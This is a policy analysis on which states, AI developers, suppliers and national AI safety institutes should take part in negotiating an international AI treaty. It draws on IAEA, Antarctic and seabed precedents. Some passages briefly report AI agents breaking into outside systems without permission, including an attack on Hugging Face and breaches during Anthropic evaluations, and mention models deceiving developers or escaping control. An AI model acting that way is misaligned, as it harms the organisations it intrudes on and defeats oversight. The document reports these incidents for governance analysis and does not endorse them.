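The resolution required a "pioneer investor", which could be a state, a state enterprise or a private company, to have spent at least $30 million, in 1982 dollars, on exploring the seabed and developing the technology to mine it. At least a tenth of that sum had to be spent on surveying the area the investor wanted to claim. Investors from industrialised countries had to reach the total before 1 January 1983, while those from developing countries had two more years.

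A state that had signed the convention certified the spending, and a preparatory commission of states then registered the investor. Registration gave the investor an exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres and priority when the authority later permitted mining. The investor had to propose an area large enough for two mines, so that the commission could keep part of it for the authority. Registration did not give the investor a vote in the commission, even if it was a company that had spent far more than the minimum.

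A company's spending could still help its government gain power. Under Article 161 of the convention, four of the 36 seats on the authority's council go to states chosen from the eight with the largest seabed investments, and investments by their companies count towards the total.

By 1994 the commission had registered seven pioneer investors, all governments or government-backed bodies. Resolution II had also listed four consortia led by Western companies, but none registered. The United States, home to several of the companies, refused to sign the convention and issued exploration licences under its own law. States had agreed on a clear test, but they could not make the companies or the American government use it.

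A similar rule for AI could exclude the developers that negotiators most need to hear from. If only participating states could certify a developer's record and the United States did not take part, OpenAI and Anthropic could meet every technical requirement and still have no government willing to sponsor them.

| | IAEA Board | Antarctic Treaty | Seabed Resolution II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | "Most advanced" in atomic technology | Substantial research in Antarctica | At least $30 million of relevant spending |
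| Judge | The outgoing Board | Existing Consultative Parties, by consensus | A certifying state, then a commission of states |
| Reward | A Board seat with a vote | A vote on treaty decisions | An exclusive claim to explore, with no vote |
| Open to companies | No | No | Yes, through a state |
| Main weakness | No agreed measure of advancement | One state can block an applicant | The leading Western consortia stayed out |

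### A core track for AI powers

The most developed proposal for a capacity test in AI diplomacy came shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025). It would divide future summits into two tracks. Track 1 would cover governance of the most advanced AI, and its members would also choose the hosts. A wider group of countries would join Track 2 to discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

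They suggested four criteria for Track 1: national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over organisations developing state-of-the-art AI, a concentration of expert talent, and existing or planned regulation. A country would not necessarily have to meet all four. On this basis they named 16 likely members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

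All 16 had taken part in the Bletchley summit. Thirteen other governments that Britain invited to Bletchley, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, would lose their places in the core group. The list has no member from Africa or Latin America, while the European Union and its member states account for six of the 16. This imbalance is not surprising, because none of the four criteria concerns whom a country would represent.

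Velasco and colleagues also wanted the leading AI companies in Track 1, as observers if states reserved membership for themselves. The proposal gives capable countries a decisive role and lets capable companies be heard, which is close to the division seabed negotiators made in 1982.

The criteria are sensible for summits, where a small group can make progress and excluded countries lose little of legal importance. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a few powerful countries might dominate such a group and that members would find it hard to agree on fair criteria. They do not say who would decide whether a country had met the criteria. Their table of options puts a question mark beside training compute, one of the possible criteria.

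Thirty people wrote the memo, including Yoshua Bengio, who later called for scientific independence from the companies, and two Google DeepMind employees. They warn that none of them necessarily agrees with every recommendation. Google DeepMind would have benefited from observer status for companies, though its employees' involvement does not discredit the idea.

### Would applicants race to qualify?

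A capacity test gives applicants a reason to acquire the capacity. This was partly the purpose in Antarctica, where the treaty's founders wanted states to do research. Only two states had gained votes before 1983, but thirteen did between 1983 and 1990. A vote had become more valuable because the Consultative Parties spent much of the 1980s negotiating rules on Antarctic mining. China, Uruguay, South Korea and Peru each opened a station on King George Island, one of the easiest places in Antarctica to reach, less than two years before gaining the vote.

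The timing is what one would expect if the rule encouraged them to build the stations, but it does not prove that they built them to qualify, since governments also wanted prestige and scientific results. The harm was modest, amounting to some crowded research sites and perhaps some duplicated science. A treaty that rewarded large training runs could do more harm, because its purpose would be to limit them.

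The temptation to build capacity just to gain admission would depend on what admission brought. A developer would hardly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model just to become an observer, but a government might subsidise a national developer if success brought a vote on limits that could last for decades. The danger of a race is therefore a strong argument against awarding votes for training capacity, but a much weaker one against inviting experienced developers to answer questions.

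A cut-off date would reduce the danger further if it had already passed when states announced it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. The rule did not stop India from testing a device in 1974, but India did not gain that status by doing so. Resolution II, by contrast, set its main deadline about eight months after states adopted it, so an investor a few million dollars short still had time to spend the difference.

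An AI conference could consider only training runs that developers had completed before states agreed to negotiate. It could leave the list open for applicants that demonstrated a capacity to comply, for example by letting inspectors measure a run, stopping one when a test found a serious danger, or keeping an accurate register of chips. A developer that wanted to attend would then have a reason to become easier to inspect. Article IV of the IAEA Statute is a precedent for this kind of test. It requires existing members to decide whether a new applicant is "able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership".

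Applicants could still stage an easy inspection and hide the difficult part of their operations, so the conference would need a reliable way to check their claims. But an applicant that exaggerated its record of good conduct would usually do less harm than one that built a larger and more dangerous model.

### When incumbents decide who qualifies

In both the IAEA and the Antarctic system, those who already have power judge the applicants, and they may believe their own criteria are fair. India warned in 1956 that a Board dominated by industrialised countries could produce "a colonial situation". The following year it received a designated seat as the most advanced state in South Asia. According to Mayhew, India in 1969 welcomed the principle that the agency needed the most advanced states to take part directly and continuously. India may have changed its mind because the arrangement had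 worked, but by then it also benefited from the arrangement.

Incumbents sometimes make room quickly for a strong newcomer. When China, a major nuclear power, joined the IAEA in 1984, the Board unanimously recommended an additional designated seat for it, without discussion. African and Asian members had by then spent seven years asking for more elected seats, without success. A company or country that suddenly caught up with the leaders in AI might also be admitted quickly, but a weaker applicant with a good claim could wait much longer.

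A numerical test, such as the $30 million threshold in Resolution II, gives incumbents less discretion. But it also lets applicants qualify more easily by spending money, and any number states choose will favor some applicants over others. An independent panel might judge the evidence more fairly than rival governments would, though states would still have to agree on its members. The conference could accept some errors by the panel in choosing advisers, because admitting one unnecessary expert does much less damage than giving a state an undeserved vote.

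### Voice for those who bear the risk

People in a country without a frontier developer could still suffer if someone used a model to make a biological weapon or if an AI system escaped control. Their governments might want stricter limits than countries that expect to profit from AI do. A capacity test for voting would exclude many of these governments from the start.

The usual compromise is to grant a voice without a vote, which the IAEA tried in 1962. After the General Conference repeatedly failed to elect African countries to the Board, Britain proposed inviting two of them to take part with every right except the vote. Some members called this "second-class membership", but Ghana and Tunisia accepted. An amendment guaranteeing three elected seats for Africa and the Middle East took effect in February 1963, and the General Conference elected Congo, Iran and Morocco later that year. The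 compromise was tolerable partly because it lasted only a year and the states concerned had a clear route to full membership.

An AI conference could use the same device for a different group. Every state would have a vote, including those with no AI industry, while developers and other experts would earn the right to speak, but not vote, based on their record. This would protect the countries that bear the risk while keeping the knowledge of those who understand the technology. It would also be more acceptable to companies than second-class status was to Ghana, because companies have no claim to a vote at a treaty conference.

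If each state has one vote, capable states such as the United States and China may refuse to join because countries that train no frontier models could outvote them. States could address this by requiring certain countries to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states with nuclear reactors that must ratify it first, and it has still not entered into force because several have not done so. A shorter list would be less likely to cause such a deadlock, but each state on it could still prevent the treaty from taking effect.

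### Keeping the test up to date

A list of capable developers could go out of date before a conference ends. Velasco and colleagues propose periodic reviews of Track 1 membership, though they don't say how often. Frequent reviews alone may not change the list much. The IAEA Board designates its most advanced members every year, yet countries have good reason to call some of them permanent. In 1969 the United States referred to "11 de facto permanent members".

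Criteria written into a treaty are particularly hard to revise. In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's Board from 35 members to 43. Two thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and Mayhew reports that by 2025 only 68 of the necessary 120 had done so, at a rate of fewer than two a year. Even at two a year, and with no new members, the remaining acceptances would take until 2051.

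An AI treaty conference should put its capacity test in its rules of procedure, which the participating states can change at a meeting, and review the list of admitted advisers between sessions. A review could add a developer or testing body that has gained relevant experience. Existing advisers could stay until states adopt the treaty text, because a government might otherwise use a review to remove an expert whose evidence it dislikes.

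## Which AI developers would qualify?

About ten companies could probably qualify for a treaty conference as frontier developers if states judged them by their models' capabilities. Judging by training compute alone might leave only a few American firms, while a revenue test would admit Xiaomi largely because it sells phones. Several laws already define a frontier developer, but legislators wrote them to decide which companies must report to regulators. A conference needs people who can explain how frontier training works, including people from companies whose models have broken into other organisations' systems.

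### Definitions in law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets the lowest threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less dangerous than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users. Developers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

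California's threshold, set by the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, is ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The legislature added the revenue test to avoid burdening smaller companies, so the test reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance.

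The original version of New York's RAISE Act applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It also covered some distilled models, which developers train cheaply on the outputs of a larger model. The governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the act in December 2025 but thought it too vague. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, which covers fewer companies. The spending test would have been more useful for a treaty conference, because a company that has spent $100 million on training has learned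 something about it, while revenue can come from any business.

Illinois adopted the same two thresholds on 6 July 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. Its law and New York's amended act both take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would require the state to publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement. If that list is published, a conference could use it as a starting point. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That would include the main Chinese developers, though it is much less certain that they would file a disclosure statement.

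These definitions may soon change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the choice of companies as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state proposed further oversight of developers on 18 November. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that no federal statute yet overrides the state laws, but that a pending bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would restrict new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If a conference simply adopted California's definition, a later change in state law could change which developers qualify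 to attend.

A company also has reason to understate its figures when crossing a threshold brings legal duties, but to exaggerate them when it brings a place at a conference. States could make exaggeration harder by asking applicants to submit the same figures that they have given to their regulators.

### The Frontier Model Forum's entry test

The Frontier Model Forum, the American developers' trade association, wrote its rules specifically to decide whom to admit. According to its *Membership* page, applicants must provide evidence that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They must also publish guidelines for managing risks, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and support outside research on safety. Members must take part in the Forum's work and help to fund it for at least three years.

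The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Developers may show this with ordinary benchmarks or with tests for dangerous capabilities, and there is no compute threshold. An applicant in late November 2026 would need a model better than any that had been in wide use since November 2025 or earlier. The Forum chose this definition so that it could include companies slightly behind the leaders.

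A standard that rises as the technology advances would keep a conference's list short. Crowell & Moring cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful in 2026 to about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If states set a compute threshold, they would have to keep raising it or admit a growing number of companies. The twelve-month comparison adjusts automatically, although applicants could still argue about which benchmarks count.

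The Forum's procedure would suit a treaty conference less well than its definition. Representatives of member companies sit on the Forum's board, and members pay for its work. A conference could use the twelve-month comparison without letting American companies judge their Chinese competitors or charging applicants for three years of membership.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treats compute as a stand-in for capabilities that regulators cannot measure before training. When choosing advisers, a treaty conference could test capabilities directly instead of using a stand-in, because it would be judging models that already exist.

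### Ten candidates

The table applies four tests to ten companies. The compute test uses the European and Californian thresholds, and the capability test uses the Forum's twelve-month comparison. "Unknown" means there is not enough public data to answer the question, and "probably" means the answer is a judgement.

| Developer | Training compute | Beats models in wide use for a year? | 2025 revenue above $500 million? | Published safety framework? |
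|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Above 10²⁵; probably above 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Probably above 10²⁶; no public figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Probably above 10²⁶; no public figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Above 10²⁶ on an outside estimate | Probably | Yes, with affiliates | Yes |
| Meta | Above 10²⁵; 10²⁶ unknown | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Unknown for its latest models | Unknown | Probably not | Unknown |
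| DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3 in 2024; 10²⁵ unknown since | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot | 3.0 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 in 2025; 10²⁵ unknown since | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Xiaomi | Unknown for its latest models | Probably | Yes, mostly from other products | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Unknown for its latest models | Probably | Probably not | Promised in Seoul; publication unknown |

Compute is the hardest column to fill because no public estimates exist for the closed models that the leading American companies released in 2026, so the table relies on indirect evidence. The law firm McDonald Hopkins expects the Illinois law, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, but has since moved to a new family of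 models.

Capability is easier to compare because outsiders can run the same tests on different models. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 in September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, Xiaomi put its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 44. The Chinese models therefore trail the American leaders but are probably better than anything in wide use a year earlier. However, a developer can train a model to do well on a known benchmark, and the scores do not measure how well its engineers understand large training runs.

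The choice of test would determine which countries' companies are admitted to the conference. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might admit only four or five companies, all of them American. A revenue test would exclude Mistral for now, although its chief executive said in January 2026 that he expected revenue of more than €1 billion that year. If he was right, Mistral would pass the test in January 2027 even if it knew no more about training than before. A test based on published frameworks would favour companies in places where the law requires them.

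Choosing developers by measured capability, with a cut-off date to avoid rewarding a race, gives the most useful list. This criterion would probably admit developers from both the United States and China, and the total would be close to the five to ten large companies that Belfield thinks international rules could focus on. Whether Mistral qualified would depend on test results. States could ask every admitted developer to submit a safety framework, so that delegates could compare the frameworks, but should not turn a company away only because its government has never required one.

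### A compute estimate that depends on one missing number

A common formula gives a rough figure for training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

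Many recent models are divided into parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. N therefore counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose a developer publishes a model with 49 billion active parameters but does not say how many tokens it used. The two token counts below are assumptions:

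- With 30 trillion tokens, training took 6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion, or about 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the EU threshold.
- With 40 trillion tokens, it took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

The model would fall under the EU's presumption if it were trained on more than about 34 trillion tokens. Outsiders can count the parameters of a published model, but inspecting it doesn't show them how many tokens it was trained on. Without that number, they can't tell whether the presumption applies.

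The formula also leaves out fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, which recital 111 of the AI Act counts along with the main training run. In the 30-trillion case, extra computation equal to about 13 per cent of the main run would push the model over the threshold. That is plausible, since DeepSeek reported that later training for its V3.2 model used more than a tenth as much computation as the main run.

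Neither version of the model would come close to California's threshold. Even with 40 trillion tokens, the main run would use only about an eighth of the compute required. But both would far exceed the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If states negotiating that ceiling used California's definition to decide which developers to admit, they could exclude one whose training runs the treaty would ban. An admission threshold should therefore be no higher than the limit under discussion, and a developer near that threshold should be able to show its records to whoever checks claims for the conference.

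### Open-weight developers and firms that adapt models

An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters, or weights, so that others can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu release models this way. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. The gap varies with the test, but a three-month lag would not make these developers' experience out of date.

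They also know things that closed developers may not. A treaty that limits compute will work for longer if it is hard to match leading models with less compute, and developers that have nearly done so can tell delegates how. They can also explain what happens when a dangerous flaw is found in a model with open weights. Moonshot cannot delete copies that others have downloaded, whereas OpenAI can withdraw a model from its own servers. A treaty article requiring developers to withdraw unsafe models would need different wording for open weights, or would have to prevent their release.

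The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July showed one advantage of open models. Nvidia said in a statement, quoted in Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, that closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. Nvidia had a commercial reason to publicise the episode, since it sells the chips on which such models run, but its account fits what Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council. A conference that heard only from developers of closed models could easily miss what defenders would lose under a ban on open weights.

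It is harder to decide whether companies that adapt other developers' models would qualify. California's law would usually exclude them, because a frontier developer must itself have used enough compute to meet the threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model originally trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and few such companies would use that much.

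Most companies that adapt existing models should not qualify as frontier developers, because they have never managed the kind of training run that the treaty would limit. If they have evidence to give on a specific subject, it would be enough to invite them to the session on that subject. For example, a company that customises open models may know how little fine-tuning it takes to remove safeguards, which would help delegates decide whether the treaty should also cover changes made after training.

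### Military and state projects

The state laws mostly do not cover models that governments build. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to individuals, companies and other non-governmental bodies. It also exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research, and Empire AI, a state-supported computing consortium. The Illinois bill also excludes government bodies, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without counting as a frontier developer under any of these laws.

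A treaty would have to cover a government AI project, but the project's engineers would not need observer status because their government could bring them as advisers. The government could also decide what they revealed, so other delegations would have no independent way to judge the project's capability, and a government might keep its best model secret. Admission rules cannot solve this problem. States would have to negotiate declarations and inspections that cover government projects as well as companies.

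Belfield considers a more ambitious arrangement, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models through a public-private partnership. He argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than competing projects run by technology companies or single states. If governments created one, the table might have far fewer American and European candidates, because companies that now compete would be contractors to the same project. The partnership's member states would speak for it, and its contractors could answer technical questions.

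Companies already do some work for armed forces, so a developer could appear as an independent observer while depending on a defence ministry for contracts. It should have to disclose those contracts. Delegates should also know if secrecy rules prevent its engineers from discussing a military model, because they might otherwise take an engineer's silence as an admission that the model is dangerous.

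### Chip makers and cloud providers

Every developer depends on chip makers. Belfield calculates that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He would let countries import advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. Such a rule would require chip makers to know where their products went and cloud providers to know what their customers were doing.

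Companies that supply chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud computing would often fail a test for frontier developers. ASML and TSMC are not known for training large models, but they could tell delegates how quickly chip supply could grow or whether a manufacturer could build a location check into each chip. A cloud provider could explain whether it can detect a customer who splits a large training run among several accounts. States should admit suppliers in a separate category, based on what they make or operate, and call them when the conference discusses chips, data centres and customer records.

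Suppliers' interests also differ from those of closed developers. In July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models while the American government was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. A few days later, Nvidia launched a 37-member alliance to build open-source security tools. Raj reports that it included Microsoft, SpaceX and Palantir, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

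Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, while OpenAI earns money when customers pay to use its closed ones. Delegates could use one side's account to test the other's only up to a point, because suppliers and developers overlap. Nvidia has invested in several developers, including Mistral. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google also designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains its own models. Suppliers should therefore disclose their investments and largest AI customers before they give evidence. A company with several roles should receive one place rather than one for each business.

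### Should a poor safety record bar a developer?

Anthropic's models, like those in the Hugging Face attack, entered systems without permission in 2026. The company disclosed in July that they had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. A strict rule against developers with serious incidents would therefore exclude two of the companies that know most about frontier training.

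There is a reasonable case for such a rule. A company that failed to contain its own agents may give poor advice on containing others', and a place at a treaty conference could help it repair its reputation. The threat of exclusion might also make developers more careful. The Frontier Model Forum requires a "track record of safety", but its criteria mainly concern published guidelines, reviews and support for research, so a developer could meet all of them and still have a serious accident.

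Excluding developers for accidents would probably do more harm than good, because it would give companies a reason to hide accidents. It would also penalise companies that look hard for problems and publish what they find, while a company that kept poor logs might appear to have a perfect record. The negotiations could also lose the engineers who dealt with an escape, who may know better than anyone which safeguards failed.

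Negotiations on an AI treaty could borrow an arrangement from aviation accident investigations. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft was designed or built may send a representative to a crash investigation. The representative can bring advisers from the manufacturer, who may understand the aircraft better than anyone else. The investigating state remains in charge, so the manufacturer can help explain the accident without deciding who was at fault.

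A conference could bar a developer for concealing a serious incident or lying about it. California already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A court's finding that a developer had broken this rule would be much better evidence than another company's complaint. If no court had ruled, a panel like the ILO's credentials committee could hear the allegation, and any exclusion would last until the developer disclosed what had happened.

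Official incident reports would not be enough to judge a company's record. Under California's law, a break-in by an AI agent counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured, the damage reaches a catastrophic level such as $1 billion, or the model deceived its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that stole data from a small company might meet none of these conditions. California's annual summaries will also not name the developers involved.

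States could instead make disclosure a condition of admission. Each developer would list every time in the previous two years that its models had entered outside systems without permission, explain what it had changed since, and send an engineer who had worked on the response. The affected organisations could submit their own accounts, and delegates could question both sides in the same session.

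## Which national AI bodies should take part, and for whom do they speak?

National AI bodies should attend mainly as technical advisers in their states' delegations, because none of them can commit its government. They could also sit on a committee that agrees on how to measure training compute and test models. Bank regulators write international standards in a similar way without a treaty, but most AI institutes lack the legal powers that make those standards effective. Taiwan needs a different arrangement, since it makes most of the world's advanced chips but has no seat at the UN.

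### Nine bodies with unequal powers

Britain founded its AI safety institute in November 2023, and other governments soon set up their own. Some are teams inside a ministry, while others are research centres or loose groups of universities. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

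CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). No statute establishes CAISSI, although a House committee advanced a bill in June that would, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

| Body | Legal basis | Published staff or budget | Tests models before release? |
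|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute; part of the technology ministry | Over 100 technical staff; roughly $80 million a year | Yes, if developers agree |
| US CAISSI | No statute when the House committee acted in June 2026; part of NIST | $10 million a year | Yes, if developers agree |
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision of 2024; enforces parts of the AI Act | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand access to a model, but developers need not submit one before release |
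| Japan AI Safety Institute | Government decision; part of a public IT agency | A few dozen staff in 2025 | No regular programme known |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026; part of a state research institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | No regular programme known |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Government designation of a university centre | S$50 million for the centre, announced in 2022 | No regular programme known |
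| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government programme under the industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | No regular programme known |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Government programme spread across universities | About ₹205 million for the wider programme on safe AI | No regular programme known |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No founding law known; a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks | No public figure known | No regular programme known |

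The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 its parent, the European Commission, has been able to require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, and to fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office cannot sign a treaty. The Commission negotiates for the EU, and the member states' governments, in the Council, authorise the talks and the signature. The directors of the other eight bodies would also need full powers from their governments.

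An institute's willingness to cooperate is weak evidence of what its government will accept. At the November meeting that produced the Paris Call, Andy Burnham offered the British institute's expertise, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, cited the Japanese institute's (Libnanews, 2026). Neither Britain nor Japan signed the declaration.

CAISI's testing depends on voluntary agreements. In May it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards for these tests, which lets evaluators see what the model could do without them.

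The British institute depends on foreign companies, and indirectly on a foreign government, for access to models. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to show it their unreleased models, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with persuading the administration to reverse its request. The Telegraph made the reversal public on 11 October, and The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* repeated its report. A conference that relied on British tests could lose them because of a decision in Washington. States could prevent this by giving named testing bodies a right of access in the treaty.

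### A testing network without China

Seven of the nine bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as do bodies from Australia, France and Kenya. India and China are not members. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), described its members as "technical organisations" in its founding statement.

Membership grew out of the agreement that eleven governments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy were among them and could have become members. But in September the American government announced that Kenya would take the last place instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). There is no sign that members had to prove they could test models.

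The United States was the first chair. In December 2025 the members adopted the present name, which drops the word "safety", and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then they had carried out three joint tests:

- In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot, which Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as a proof of concept. They used Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had already released.
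- In February 2025 Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese.
- In July 2025 members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

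The members have shown that they can develop and apply a shared method, which treaty inspectors would also have to do. The exercises are weaker evidence that they could jointly examine a secret model, since the first two used models that anyone could download. American participation also seems to have faded. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second test, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list it for the third.

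The network has since concentrated on common methods. In February 2026 its members agreed that evaluators should state their aims in advance, estimate uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They had not settled how much to publish when a result could help an attacker, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. By July they had completed guidance for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and drawing out a model's full abilities, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises.

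None of this establishes how much risk a government should accept. Before the network first met, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged members to also seek agreement on developers' safety frameworks. A treaty that let institutes stop a training run, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, would need a shared threshold for doing so.

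China's absence would matter most if a conference asked the network to check whether developers were complying with the treaty. China could reasonably object to foreign institutes judging its companies using tests that no Chinese institute had helped write. The American member's mandate is particularly awkward for such work. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include assessing the systems of "adversaries" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The center has already assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

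Admitting the Chinese association would solve only part of the problem. Its members include respected researchers, who could compare methods with their foreign counterparts. But the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews many generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. If a network member had to be able to act on test results, that agency would be the stronger candidate.

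### Adviser or separate participant?

An institute that joins its state's delegation can attend closed drafting groups as an adviser. Each state still has one position, and other governments know who can negotiate it.

An institute with its own seat could answer questions from any delegation. Two existing proposals would link the institutes more closely to international forums, though neither would let them negotiate. Velasco and colleagues recommend that future AI summits work regularly with the network. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes connecting the institutes' work to the UN scientific panel, a link that could give countries without an institute some say in what the institutes measure.

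Giving an institute its own seat would not make it neutral. The American centre said in February that it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). Its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. If it sat apart from the American delegation at talks on compute limits, two parties would be arguing for American interests.

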